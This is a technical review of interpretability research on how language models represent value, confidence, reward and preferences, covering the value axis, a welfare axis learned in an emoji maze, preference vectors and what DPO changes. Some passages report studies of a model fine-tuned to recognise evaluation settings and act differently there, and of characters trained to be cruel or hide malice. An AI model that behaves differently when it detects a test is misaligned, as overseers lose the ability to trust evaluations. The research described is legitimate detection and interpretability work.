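Better value estimates helped training only slightly. When Chen and colleagues added Hista to DAPO, the average math score rose from 53.1% to 53.6% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and from 60.7% to 62.2% for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model. For a smaller Qwen 3 model, the average fell by 0.4 points.

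### When correctness is also the reward

These experiments give good evidence that language models encode information about whether their answers will be correct. The evidence is strongest for finished answers and for a model's average success on a problem. For unfinished attempts, Hista and the guided search both suggest that models encode some information about progress, but the readouts are rough.

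In nearly all of the experiments on a model's own answers, a checker labeled each answer as correct or incorrect, and only correct answers earned the reward. Expected reward was therefore equal to the probability of being correct, so a probe's accuracy can't show which of the two, if either, the model represents.

Some findings suggest that value neurons track correctness. The overlap between the value neurons of the original Qwen model and its trained versions suggests that much of the information was there before reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Xu and colleagues also found value neurons in general-purpose chat models such as Llama 3.1, which was trained partly on human preferences, and people don't always prefer the correct answer. A model can learn a good deal about which solutions work just by predicting text that contains both good and bad ones.

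The probes also don't show what a model prefers. Zeroing the value neurons made the model worse at math, but this doesn't show whether it chose steps because they raised its expected success. A more specific test would be to raise or lower the value estimate and see whether the model becomes more likely to check its work or start over. Xu and colleagues describe this kind of steering as a natural next step. They also hypothesize that a mismatch between a model's value estimates and its behavior might help reveal that it is behaving differently because it recognizes a test.

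To learn what training rewarded, researchers would need a model trained with a reward that differed from correctness. Even then, a probe fitted to labels for correct answers would not show that the model had been rewarded for agreeing with users, because the labels would not record agreement.

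## Directions that track how well the model is doing

A probe fitted to correctness labels finds correctness, or something correlated with it. Two studies from 2026 avoided such labels by comparing a model's activations when a task was going well with those when it was going badly. Success in these tasks was arbitrary, such as adding a dash to a paragraph or stepping on a picture of a ruler. Both studies also trained models toward arbitrary goals, so that earning a reward no longer meant getting the right answer.

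### Subtracting averages and adding them back

A researcher builds a *difference-of-means direction* by collecting hidden states from good and bad situations at the same layer, averaging each group, and subtracting the bad average from the good one. If hidden states had only two numbers, a good average of (3, 2) and a bad average of (1, 1) would give the direction (2, 1).

The researcher then scores new hidden states by how far they extend along this direction, which is called their *projection*. For a hidden state of (2, 3), this is

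(2 × 2 + 3 × 1) / √(2² + 1²) = 3.13

Some researchers also divide by the length of the hidden state, here √13, to get the *cosine similarity*, which is 0.87. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

This method works with few examples because, unlike training a probe, it doesn't adjust weights to reduce errors. But the direction also includes anything else that differs on average between the two groups.

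Steering uses the same direction in reverse:

new hidden state = old hidden state + α × direction scaled to length 1

With α = 2, the hidden state (2, 3) becomes (3.79, 3.89). A negative α pushes the state toward the bad end. The researcher makes this change at one layer, for some or all tokens, and the later layers compute with the altered vectors. A strong enough push in any direction turns a model's output into nonsense, so researchers usually set α relative to the typical length of a hidden state. They can also add random vectors of the same length to see how much of an effect comes from the disturbance alone.

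### The value axis

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) built such a direction for Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, from a guessing game. The player rewrites a series of paragraphs to meet a hidden criterion, such as containing a dash or naming a musical instrument. The player gets up to five attempts per paragraph, and the only feedback is +1 or −1 after each attempt. The player works out the criterion somewhere between the second and sixth paragraphs, and succeeds on the first try from then on.

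Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 300 games in Qwen's style, which let the researchers choose when the discovery happened. They then recorded Qwen's activations on the finished text. From each game they took the first paragraph after the discovery and split it at the token that met the criterion. In their example, the player already knows that the criterion is a dash and writes "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it." The *value axis* is the average activation after that token minus the average before it.

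The axis separated tokens after the split from tokens before it with an AUROC above 0.95 on 25 criteria that Jiang and colleagues had not used to build the axis. The axis therefore isn't specific to dashes or instruments. But in both the old and new games, the tokens after the split always come later in the paragraph, so a direction that measured only position would also do well on this test.

The split is also an odd place to look for a change in expected reward. Suppose the player is 90% sure of the criterion and almost certain to include the dash. The chance of earning +1 is about 0.90 both before and after the dash, even though the dash meets the requirement. Expected reward rises much more when the first +1 confirms the player's guess. Jiang and colleagues built a second direction from roughly that contrast, and that direction later behaved differently from the value axis.

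They also calculated which tokens the value axis makes more likely. The top 30 include Chinese phrases for "figure out a way" and "bonus points", which fit the idea of being on the right track, but the first two mean "other issues" and "omission".

### Confidence, backtracking and code

Tasks unrelated to the game provide better evidence. Jiang and colleagues had Qwen attempt 455 problems from AIME, a difficult high-school math competition, then asked it whether its answer was correct. The reading on the axis was higher when Qwen replied "yes" than when it replied "no". When they asked whether the answer was incorrect, the pattern reversed, so the axis doesn't just detect agreement.

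The model's confidence on each problem was measured by sampling its reply 100 times. The reading along the axis just before the reply separated problems where the model mostly said "yes" from the rest with an AUROC above 0.75. This test compares the axis with what the model says about its answer, not with whether the answer was right.

The axis also tracked changes of mind. About 35% of the attempts contained a phrase such as "Wait" or "Actually". These attempts had lower average readings than the others at the same stage of the solution, and the reading dropped sharply just before the phrase.

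Jiang and colleagues compared correct solutions to 225 programming problems with damaged versions. They measured the separation along the axis with *Cohen's d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. It was 1.05 when they shuffled the lines and 0.69 when they replaced variable names with single characters. Code with bugs or syntax errors was harder to distinguish from correct code. A good estimate of whether the code works should have changed more for the bugs, since renaming variables doesn't normally affect what a program does. The model may predict that badly named code contains mistakes, but the axis may also just respond to how well written the code looks.

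They then steered the model at layer 21, on every token of the prompt and the answer. Pushing toward high value made the model more likely to say that a partial solution would turn out correct, and less likely to backtrack. It also wrote programs with fewer lines, comments and type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds). Pushing toward low value had the opposite effects, including long, rambling comments. General damage to the model probably wouldn't make positive and negative pushes have opposite effects on all these measures.

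A direction for confidence would have the same effects on backtracking. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) built one without any game or feedback. The researchers asked three 32-billion-parameter models to rate their confidence from 0 to 9 whenever they proposed an answer partway through their reasoning. They then subtracted the average activation at low ratings from the average at high ones.

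Steering along the confidence direction changed how likely the model was to backtrack by continuing with a word like "Wait". For comparison, Cheng and colleagues built a commitment direction by contrasting the last proposal in each solution, after which the model stopped, with earlier ones. Both directions changed the chance of backtracking by similar amounts. In Olmo 3, one of the three models, the difference between steering up and steering down was 0.59 for the confidence direction and 0.56 for the commitment direction. But the confidence direction changed Olmo's stated confidence by up to 4.7 points, and the commitment direction by only 1.1. This suggests that confidence affects backtracking, and that the value axis may work in the same way.

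To distinguish a forecast of success from a preference, researchers need a task where the model chooses between options and there is no correct answer.

### Training a model to prefer a word

Jiang and colleagues used DPO to train 50 versions of Qwen, each to pick one particular word, such as "accordion", from a list of four or five. They then placed each word from a list in the model's answer and checked which had the highest reading on the value axis. They also trained ten models to avoid a word.

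| Measurement | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Model picks the preferred word | 27% | 88% |
| Preferred word has the highest reading | 21% | 36.2% |
| Avoided word has the lowest reading | 21.9% | 27.3% |

In 44 of the 50 models, the preferred word had the highest reading on the axis more often after training than before, although DPO's loss doesn't refer to the axis. Training on preferences therefore shifted the readings toward what it rewarded, but this shift was much smaller than the change in behavior. After training, the models nearly always picked the preferred word, but another word had a higher reading in almost two thirds of the trials.

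The change carried over to ordinary sentences containing the preferred word, where that word's reading rose about 25 times as much as the average for the other 49 words. The change also seemed to affect unrelated work. When Jiang and colleagues told the models to use the preferred word in function and variable names, the programs became shorter and had fewer comments, as they did under positive steering. Avoided words had the opposite effect, and other words had little effect.

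Something other than expected reward could explain these results. DPO makes the preferred word more probable, so the axis might track probability. The same confusion between policy and value affects studies of neurons. The shorter programs might come from the style of the training examples. If those examples were one-word answers, like the answers in the tests, the model could have learned to treat the preferred word as a cue to be brief.

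Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the axis measures how strongly the model prefers an option. If it did, the preferred word should have a high reading as soon as the model processes it in the user's list. In ten of the trained models, the preferred word had the highest reading in that list 19.3% of the time before DPO and 20.2% after. In the model's own answer, it had the highest reading 24.1% of the time before DPO and 35.9% after.

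They then returned to the original model and steered only the tokens of one option in the user's list. If steering made the option more attractive, the model should pick it more often. Without steering, the model picked it about 38% of the time. Pushing along the value axis didn't raise this rate, and a strong push in either direction lowered it.

The second direction from the guessing game, called the *boundary axis*, gave different results. It compares the paragraph after the first +1 with the paragraph before it. After DPO, the preferred word ranked first on this axis more often, both in the user's list and in the answer. Steering an option in the list along the axis had a small effect, raising the rate at which the model picked that option from 37.7% to 44.1%.

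Jiang and colleagues conclude that the value axis measures the model's confidence in its own course, while the boundary axis measures how good something is, meaning how likely it is to win approval. The steering results support the first reading. Jiang and colleagues also suggest that the boundary axis may be closer to expected reward, because it comes from the point in the game where expected reward rises most.

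### Fine-tuning and tests

The value axis also responds to training that involves no rewards or preferences. When Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to imitate solutions from GSM8K or ARC, readings rose for answers to new questions from the same benchmark, but not for answers to questions from MATH500, which the model had not trained on. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model becomes more confident as its ability in a subject improves. But imitation also makes a certain style of answer more familiar, which might raise the readings even if the model doesn't get better at the problems.

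They next took readings on more than 57,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, just before the model would begin its answer. In the quarter of prompts with the highest readings, 33% were requests to extract information from a text, compared with 0% in the lowest quarter. Questions about whether Taiwan is part of China had some of the lowest readings. These patterns were absent when they applied the same axis to the base version of Qwen, which had learned only to predict text. Later training must have produced the patterns, but the readings don't show how. A low reading on a political question could reflect penalties during training or the model's uncertainty about what to say.

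In the last case, Jiang and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to recognize tests. Those researchers had fine-tuned Nemotron, a 49-billion-parameter model, on invented documents that described a company called Wood Labs as an evaluator of AI systems. They had also trained it to write type hints when the context suggested it was being evaluated. Jiang and colleagues built a new value axis from the original Nemotron, and the axis reached an AUROC of about 0.8 on new criteria. They then gave the original and fine-tuned models coding questions with a system prompt that mentioned either Wood Labs or an ordinary deployment.

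The original model's readings hardly differed between the two settings. The fine-tuned model had higher readings for Wood Labs, with a Cohen's d of about 0.7. If both sets of readings follow a bell curve with the same spread, this corresponds to an AUROC of 0.69. The model may associate tests with reward, or tests may have clearer criteria for success, as Jiang and colleagues suggest. Fine-tuning also made Wood Labs a familiar name, and the GSM8K and ARC results make it plausible that familiarity alone raises the reading.

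### The emoji maze

The value axis comes from text describing rewards that were never used to train the model. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's it going?*, instead built their direction from a model that had received rewards in training. They wanted a task with no emotional associations, so they designed a maze made of emoji.

In *Do bots feel bad?*, a critical review of research on pleasant and unpleasant states in language models, Williams (2026) describes an experiment in which a model moves through a grid maze. Each tile shows one of three emoji. One earns a positive reward, one a negative reward, and the third a very small penalty per step. The researchers call these Gold, Mold and Path, but the model sees only the emoji, which are a ruler, a card index and a receipt. At each step the prompt lists the four neighboring tiles, and the model replies with N, E, S or W. The main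 model was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, which learned the maze through reinforcement learning.

After training, Han and colleagues built a Gold vector by averaging the activations on routes that ended on Gold and subtracting the average for all other routes. They built a Mold vector in the same way. They also built control vectors from the model before maze training.

The Gold and Mold vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions, which suggests that they are two ends of one axis. Part of this opposition comes from how the researchers built the vectors. If the averages for Gold, Mold and Path were equally far apart, and the other two averages counted equally in each subtraction, the cosine between the Gold and Mold vectors would be −0.5 even if the three kinds of route were otherwise unrelated. As a stricter check, the researchers subtracted only the average for Path. Equally spaced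 averages would then give a cosine of +0.5, but the vectors still pointed in opposite directions.

Even a dull emoji could have associations that affect the result. Han and colleagues therefore swapped the emoji, penalizing the one they had rewarded before. The effects depended on the reward rather than the picture. They also appeared in models of other sizes and families, and with other reinforcement learning algorithms.

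The Mold vector makes words about failure and impossibility more likely. Williams reports four effects of steering with it:

- The model answers questions about itself and the emoji in more negative terms.
- When it solves a problem, it can get stuck in a loop of doubt, repeatedly announcing a mistake and starting over.
- It gives a lower probability to "True" when asked whether its own answer is correct.
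- It refuses more requests.

Adding the Gold vector made the model more positive, more confident and more willing to comply. Han and colleagues call the direction a *functional welfare axis*. They use "welfare" to mean how well things are going relative to the system's goals, and they do not claim that the model experiences anything.

The axis is also slightly aligned with emotion. The researchers found a cosine of 0.12 between it and the main dimension of a set of emotion vectors, which runs from unpleasant emotions to pleasant ones. Two random directions in a model of this size seldom have a cosine beyond 0.05 either way. Still, a cosine of 0.12 corresponds to an angle of 83 degrees, which is almost perpendicular. The better evidence is that Gold fell on the pleasant side and Mold on the unpleasant side, while the control vectors didn't separate in this way.

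### Forecasting success or registering it

A value estimate has to rise before the reward arrives. The maze vectors come from the move that takes the model onto Gold or Mold, when the prompt already shows what is on the next tile. Williams argues that the axis therefore represents outcomes the model has reached or is about to reach. A researcher could test for a forecast by checking whether the reading rises several moves earlier, when the model is on a good route but not yet next to Gold.

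The same problem affects the evidence from other tasks. Han and colleagues found that the axis tracks success on math problems, but Williams points out that they took the reading immediately after telling the model whether its answer was right. A high reading at that point shows that the model responds to positive feedback. Han and colleagues also report that, among answers given with similar confidence, readings were higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones. This suggests that the axis carries some information beyond confidence, but if the model had already been told the result, the difference isn't evidence that the axis predicts success.

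Williams also finds no evidence that the model uses the axis to choose between options. Using it that way would require a separate reading for each option and a comparison between them. Backtracking could be a simple form of such a choice, where the model changes course once the reading falls below some level, but no one has shown this. The axis has no demonstrated role in learning either, and maze training could update the parameters without it. A different direction, the preference vector, does influence which of two tasks a model chooses.

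Steering along the axis is also hard to interpret because, as *desiderata for functional welfare experiments on llms* argues, the axis combines a record of success or failure with the model's reactions to it. Steering toward Gold might calm those reactions or make the model falsely believe it has succeeded, and either could make the model sound more confident.

### Pretraining or reward training

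Han and colleagues took the Gold and Mold vectors from the maze-trained model and added them to the model from before maze training. The vectors had the same four effects there, so the direction already existed before the maze training. Training gave the direction a new use by placing stepping on a ruler, which previously had no particular place on the axis, at the good end.

The model's developers had already post-trained it, which could have created the axis. But the effects also appeared in models that had only learned to predict text, and most of the effects persisted when the researchers taught the maze by supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. Predicting text may therefore be enough for a model to learn a direction for how well things are going.

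Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, provide independent evidence that later training uses an older direction. They built their direction by contrasting passages about states such as contentment and relief with passages about distress and dread. A model then wrote passages about two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7". The researchers ran the model on the finished text again, steering it only during the passages about one place. They then turned steering off and asked it to choose between the two places.

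In five of seven models, a more positive push made the model favor that place more, even though the text was the same in every condition. The effect was about as strong when the passages described another person's visit, which suggests that the model had marked the place as good or bad rather than recorded how its own visit had gone.

Berg and Kaiser repeated the test on versions of one model, OLMo-2-32B, saved after each stage of training. The direction barely changed after pretraining, with cosines close to 1 between versions. Its effect on choices was small in the pretrained model, grew with supervised fine-tuning, and was close to its final size after DPO. They conclude that DPO connected an existing direction to the model's choices. However, the effect of openly positive or negative wording grew in the same way, so the pretrained model may not have learned to answer such questions consistently,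 whatever it represented about the two places.

### Reading a training goal from the axis

In both main studies, steering toward the good end of the axis raises a model's stated confidence and reduces backtracking. The studies may still have found different directions, since even the value axis and the boundary axis, which came from the same games, had different effects on choice. Jiang and colleagues didn't test whether pretraining or later training created the value axis, while Han and colleagues have good evidence that their direction comes from pretraining.

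If the direction comes from pretraining, finding it in a model doesn't show what later training rewarded. The useful evidence is which situations have high readings and how these differ from the readings before that training. DPO raised the readings of preferred words, and maze training moved the ruler to the good end of the direction. So the comparison suggested for log ratios, between an answer that agrees with a mistaken user and one that corrects the user, would also work with changes in these readings.

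If readings on the value axis rose for agreeing answers, that would not be enough to conclude that training rewarded agreement. Imitation also raised these readings, and supervised fine-tuning on the maze had most of the same effects as reinforcement learning. The model might have learned to expect approval for agreeing answers, or it might only have become more used to writing them.

The training goal was also known in both studies. Finding an unknown goal would mean searching many candidates for the one whose reading rose most. The 25-fold difference between preferred words and other words in ordinary sentences suggests that this is feasible, but only weakly, because it compares averages. If the other words' changes nearly cancel out, the ratio can be large even when several of their readings rise more than the preferred word's in a particular model. Ranking all 50 words by how much their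 readings rose in each model would show how often the trained word comes first.

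## Recovering what preference training rewarded

Training rewarded one arbitrary thing in the emoji maze and one in the lists of words. Training on human preference data rewards many things at once, by amounts that nobody has written down. A readout would have to recover how much training rewarded each one, and researchers can check this only if they know the reward in detail.

### A known reward for every word

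Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, made the first direct attempt. They define a *learned feedback pattern* as a difference in a model's activations that training causes and that makes its outputs score better. To know the reward exactly, they took it from VADER, a dictionary in which people rated the sentiment of words from −4 to 4. The models had to continue the opening of a film review, and the reward for the text was

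reward = sum of the ratings of its words / 5

with a floor of −10 and a ceiling of 10. If the only rated words in a review are "loved" (2.9), "great" (3.1) and "weak" (−1.9), it earns 4.1 / 5 = 0.82. Marks and colleagues used PPO to train three small models, with 70 to 160 million parameters, on this reward.

They then looked for the ratings inside the trained models:

1. They picked the five layers whose parameters had changed most and trained sparse autoencoders on the activations there.
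2. They collected sets of three texts that differed in one word, such as "great", "okay" or "awful" at the end of a sentence about a movie.
3. They measured the distance between the features for "great" and those for "okay", and used it as a positive label for "great". The distance between "awful" and "okay", with a minus sign, became the label for "awful".
4. They fitted a linear probe to predict these labels from the features, then compared its predictions with the dictionary.

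Suppose there were only two features, with values of (1, 1) for "okay", (4, 5) for "great" and (1, 4) for "awful". "Great" is a distance of 5 from "okay", so its label would be 5. "Awful" is a distance of 3 from "okay", and its label would be −3. The size of a label depends only on the activations, so a close match with the ratings would be evidence that the model had learned the ratings.

The match was poor. Marks and colleagues measured it with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The last column converts τ into the share of pairs in the right order, ignoring ties.

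| Model | Kendall's τ | p-value | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70M | 0.042 | 0.26 | 52% |
| Pythia, 160M | 0.093 | 0.014 | 55% |
| GPT-Neo, 125M | 0.023 | 0.48 | 51% |
| Probe with random weights | −0.037 | 0.55 | 48% |

Only the result for the larger Pythia model is statistically significant, and even for that model the probe ordered pairs of words just slightly better than chance.

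The probes did better at telling good words from bad ones, giving the correct sign to 76 to 92% of words, depending on the model and the kind of word. But the researchers had used the dictionary to decide which words got positive labels, so the probes learned the signs from the dictionary rather than from the model. Ranking words of the same sign is a fairer test. Among negative words alone, τ was 0.02, 0.104 and 0.097 for the three models. None of these is significant at the usual 5% level, although the paper calls two of them significant.

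In GPT-Neo, the probe gave "precious" a value of −0.81, while the word's true rating was 2.7. Marks and colleagues present this kind of gap as a divergence between what the model learned and what training rewarded. However, GPT-Neo had the weakest correlation of the models, so the probe may have been wrong about the word. The probe also gave "reluctantly" a value of 1.7, against a true rating of −0.4. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by checking whether the trained model avoids "precious" when it writes reviews.

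Errors were smaller for words that the trained model wrote more often. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned too little about the rare words. The probe probably also had fewer examples of them.

### Near-perfect accuracy on a coarser task

Marks and colleagues also used DPO to train four models, including the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, on pairs of whole responses. One version of each model learned to prefer helpful and harmless responses, and another learned to prefer toxic ones. A larger language model then wrote good, neutral and bad versions of test conversations. A probe classified the activations as positive or negative with at least 99.8% accuracy for every model.

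The probe could reach this accuracy without detecting anything the model learned from preference training. Its labels come from distances between activations, and any two different texts produce some distance. A label's sign depends only on whether the text was the good or the bad rewrite. The probe therefore only has to separate harmless text from harmful text to do well, and a model could represent that difference after ordinary pretraining.

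The problem is clearer in the models trained to be toxic. Training rewarded toxicity in these models, so the researchers swapped the positive and negative labels. Probe accuracy was 99.80 to 99.90% for these models and 99.90 to 100% for the models trained to be helpful. Accuracy was almost the same under opposite rewards because a probe can learn "harmful is negative" as easily as "harmful is positive" when the researcher supplies the labels.

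The definition of a learned feedback pattern requires comparing each model with itself before fine-tuning, but Marks and colleagues report no probe on the earlier models. Such a probe would have shown how much the training added. Their only baseline, the one with random weights in the table, is an untrained probe on a trained model, and they used it only for the word ratings.

In a side experiment, the researchers compared a model trained on a different sentiment reward with the original model. GPT-4 described 50 features from the trained 70-million-parameter Pythia model, and 21 of the descriptions mentioned opinions or reviews of films, compared with 13 for the original. The researchers caution that they had shown GPT-4 only film reviews, which would make many features seem to be about films. They conclude that the descriptions can't show that the model had internalized its reward.

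### Decoding preferences before and after training

In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) probed the same models before and after preference training. For each pair of answers from a public preference dataset, they subtracted the rejected answer's final hidden state from the preferred answer's. The probe classified whether a difference had its original sign or the reverse. They did this for three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters and six training methods.

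A probe could already separate preferred answers from rejected ones in the original models, as expected, since their developers had trained them to follow instructions. GRPO made the answers easier to separate, PPO changed little, and DPO made them harder to separate in two of the three models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3. Yet both models scored slightly higher after DPO on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, with Llama 3.2 rising from 6.33 to 6.45 and Qwen3 from 7.35 to 7.39. How well a probe decodes preferences is therefore a poor measure of how much preference training changed a model's behavior.

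Other studies also find that much of the information is present before preference training. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) reports that pretrained models already encode preference information, and uses probes on them to label new training data. *Probing Preference Representations* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models for six qualities, such as harmlessness and verbosity. Probes on the best reward model built from Llama-3.1-8B averaged 79.6%, compared with 75.2% for a baseline built from the same chat model. The largest gain was in harmlessness, from 80.4% to 90.9%. The paper describes its baselines as reward models trained on open preference data, so the gap probably reflects differences in preference training rather than the whole effect of that training.

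### A direction fitted to the model's choices

Another approach is to measure what the trained model prefers and then look for those preferences inside it. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks at a time and told them to choose one and complete it. The 6,000 tasks included real user requests, competition math, harmful requests and prompts that set values against each other.

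From the choices, they calculated a *utility* for each task, a number that predicts how often the model picks it. An earlier report on the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, gives the formula:

probability of choosing A over B = Φ(utility of A − utility of B)

Here Φ is the chance that a random draw from a standard bell curve falls below the number in brackets. If A's utility is 1 higher than B's, the model picks A about 84% of the time. Gemma strongly preferred math and fiction and strongly avoided harmful requests.

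The researchers then showed the model one task at a time, recorded the hidden state at the end of the user's message, and fitted a linear probe to predict the task's utility from that state. They call the probe's weights the *preference vector*. On new tasks, the predicted and measured utilities had a correlation of 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When they fitted the probe without one topic, such as coding, and tested it on that topic, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87.

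A high correlation doesn't show that the model represents how much it likes a task. If Gemma likes math, a probe that detects math will predict many of its choices. Gilg and colleagues distinguish a *descriptive* representation, such as "this is a math problem", from an *evaluative* one, which represents how favorable the task is to the model in its current situation. They tried to tell the two apart by changing the model's preferences while keeping the task the same.

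In one test, researchers told the model that it adored or hated something, such as cheese. The changes in the probe's predictions matched the changes in the model's choices of tasks on that subject, with a correlation of 0.95. A probe that recognized only the words "adore" and "cheese" might do as well, so the researchers also tested conflicting instructions. For example, a model told that it loved cheese but found math tedious was given a math problem about cheese. The correlation was still 0.88 in this test.

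They also gave the model ten-sentence biographies that differed only in the last sentence, which described either a love or a dislike of some subject. In 36 of 40 comparisons with Gemma, the task on that subject had the largest change in predicted utility of the 50 tasks.

The most informative test used a prompt that told Gemma to be a character who enjoys cruelty. The researchers paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, filled in an answer that carried out each request, and took the reading at the end of the answer. For comparison, they fitted a second probe to the outputs of a text encoder, a separate model that turns text into vectors for purposes such as search. The table gives the average reading for harmful tasks minus the average for harmless ones:

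| Probe | Ordinary assistant | Cruel character |
|---|---|---|
| On Gemma's hidden states | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| On the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

With the cruel character, Gemma's readings were higher for the harmful tasks, while the text encoder's were still higher for the harmless ones. This is good evidence that the preference vector captures more than the content of the task. But the reversal appeared only in Gemma's readings taken after the answer. In Gemma's readings at the end of the request, and in Qwen's, the difference shrank toward zero without changing sign. The text encoder also isn't a purely descriptive baseline, because an instruction to lie reversed its readings for true and false statements.

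The earlier report also tested how much of this signal existed before post-training. It fitted a probe to the hidden states of the pretrained Gemma model to predict the chat model's choices. On topics left out of the fitting, the correlation was 0.63, compared with 0.82 for a probe fitted to the chat model's own hidden states. The gap was widest for harmful requests, security, math and coding, which post-training emphasizes.

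Such a gap could point to what training rewarded, but it has other possible causes. In the discussion below the report, its author says that a strong text encoder did almost as well as the pretrained model, so the pretrained model's signal may be mostly descriptive. The chat model's reading also came from a marker at the start of its reply, while the pretrained model's came from the last token of the prompt. Post-training may simply teach a model to gather information at that marker.

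### Steering choices and removing the direction

Gilg and colleagues next added the preference vector to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other, in layer 23 of Gemma. With the vector scaled to 6% of the typical length of a hidden state, the model chose the first task about 99% of the time. When they reversed the signs, it chose that task about 1% of the time. Random vectors of the same size had no effect. The researchers chose the 6% limit after seeing the results, but the effect is far too large for that choice to explain.

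Pushing a listed option along the value axis didn't make the model choose it more often, whereas pushing it along a direction fitted to choices did. The value axis was fitted to progress in a guessing game and mostly affects confidence.

But Gemma can also choose without the preference vector, perhaps because other directions carry the same information. Removing the vector from every hidden state in a layer left 98 to 99% of Gemma's choices the same, while removing a random direction changed more of them. Steering barely worked in Qwen, even though the probe predicted Qwen's preferences better than Gemma's. The difference between pushing up and pushing down was 6 percentage points in a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, compared with 94 points in Gemma.

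### The same probe on different characters

A language model's preferences depend on which character it is playing. Gilg and colleagues measured Gemma's choices as its ordinary assistant and as six other characters, including a mathematician, a slacker and the cruel character. They then applied the assistant's probe to Gemma's hidden states as it played each of the other six.

If the probe only repeated the assistant's preferences, its predictions would have about the same correlation with another character's utilities as the assistant's utilities do. For the cruel character, the assistant's utilities had a correlation of −0.15, but the probe's predictions had a correlation of +0.24. The probe also did better than this baseline for all the other characters. Steering with the assistant's preference vector worked on every character and could make the cruel one choose harmless tasks.

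The transfer was only partial. When a probe trained on one of the six non-assistant characters was applied to another's hidden states, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.67 with the first character's preferences and 0.43 with the second's. The probe therefore carried over much of the first character's fixed likes and dislikes.

These characters came from prompts, but preference training changes a model's parameters. To test the effect of such a change, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen to be cruel. Predictions from the original model's probe then had a correlation of −0.10 with the new model's preferences, and predictions from the new model's probe had a correlation of 0.05 with the original's preferences. A probe from the original Llama-3.1-8B did better on eleven versions of that model that other researchers had fine-tuned into characters. It beat the baseline on all eleven,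 although the correlation was only 0.25 for a version trained to hide malice.

A probe fitted before training may therefore miss what training changed. A new probe fitted to the cruel Qwen model's choices did predict its preferences, with a correlation of 0.71, but the researchers had to observe those choices first. If the choices used for fitting don't reveal a preference, the probe has no example of it to learn from.

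### Values inherited from the base model

Some of a model's preferences predate preference training. This is also true of reward models, which developers usually build from existing language models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked ten leading reward models questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. They had the models score every token in the vocabulary as an answer, rather than sampling answers.

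Two reward models from the same developer were trained on the same preference data, but the one built from Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built from Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest. Across the ten models and 27 positive questions of this kind, the Llama-based models ranked words about personal achievement higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. On 27 negative questions, such as what is the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed.

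The difference was already present in the probabilities that the original language models gave to these words, both before and after instruction tuning. To compare two models over a whole vocabulary, Christian and colleagues adapted the log ratio:

score = average of the two probabilities × log(Llama's probability / Gemma's probability)

The plain log ratio can be very large for tokens that both models almost never write. If Llama gives a token a probability of one in a million and Gemma gives it one in a billion, the log ratio is 6.9, but the weighted score is only 0.0000035. A token with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 has a smaller log ratio, 1.1, but a much larger weighted score, 0.22.

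As a check, they fine-tuned Gemma to favor ten words related to authority, then tried to recover those words by comparing the new model with the original. The weighted score recovered them better than any other measure they tried. When they compared a small Llama chat model with a small Gemma one, "Freedom" had the highest score of all 85,517 tokens and "Love" had the second lowest. Neither model was trained from the other, so this score measures a difference between them, not a reward used to train either one.

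Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preferences, the gap between the two narrowed over the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Removing most of it took around 100,000 preferences from another dataset. A pair of reward models from other researchers still had a large gap after more than 630,000 preferences, but those researchers used a training method designed to preserve part of the original language model.

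This makes it harder to say what preference training rewarded. If a developer trains a model against a reward model built from Gemma, the scores will reflect both the preferences of the people who compared answers and biases inherited from Gemma. Even a perfect readout of the reward would contain a mixture of the two.

### What DPO changes inside the network

The clearest before-and-after comparisons come from work on toxic language, where researchers can trace the change to individual neurons. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of neurons. A neuron responds to certain patterns in the hidden state by adding its own fixed vector to that state, scaled by how active the neuron is.

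Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained a toxicity probe on GPT-2 medium. They looked for neurons whose output vectors pointed in the probe's direction, and found several that made swear words and insults more likely. They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. The average toxicity of its answers to provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208, on a scale from 0 to 1.

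DPO hardly changed the toxic neurons. Their output vectors, like all of the model's other parameters, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals. The neurons became less active because small adjustments throughout the network shifted the hidden states away from the patterns that triggered them. When Lee and colleagues made the neurons easier to trigger, the toxic language returned.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested whether quieter toxic neurons explain the whole effect. They took four models as they were before DPO and set selected neurons to their average activity after DPO, leaving everything else alone. The table gives the toxicity of the resulting text:

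| Model | Before DPO | 256 most toxic neurons changed | All toxicity-reducing neurons changed | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
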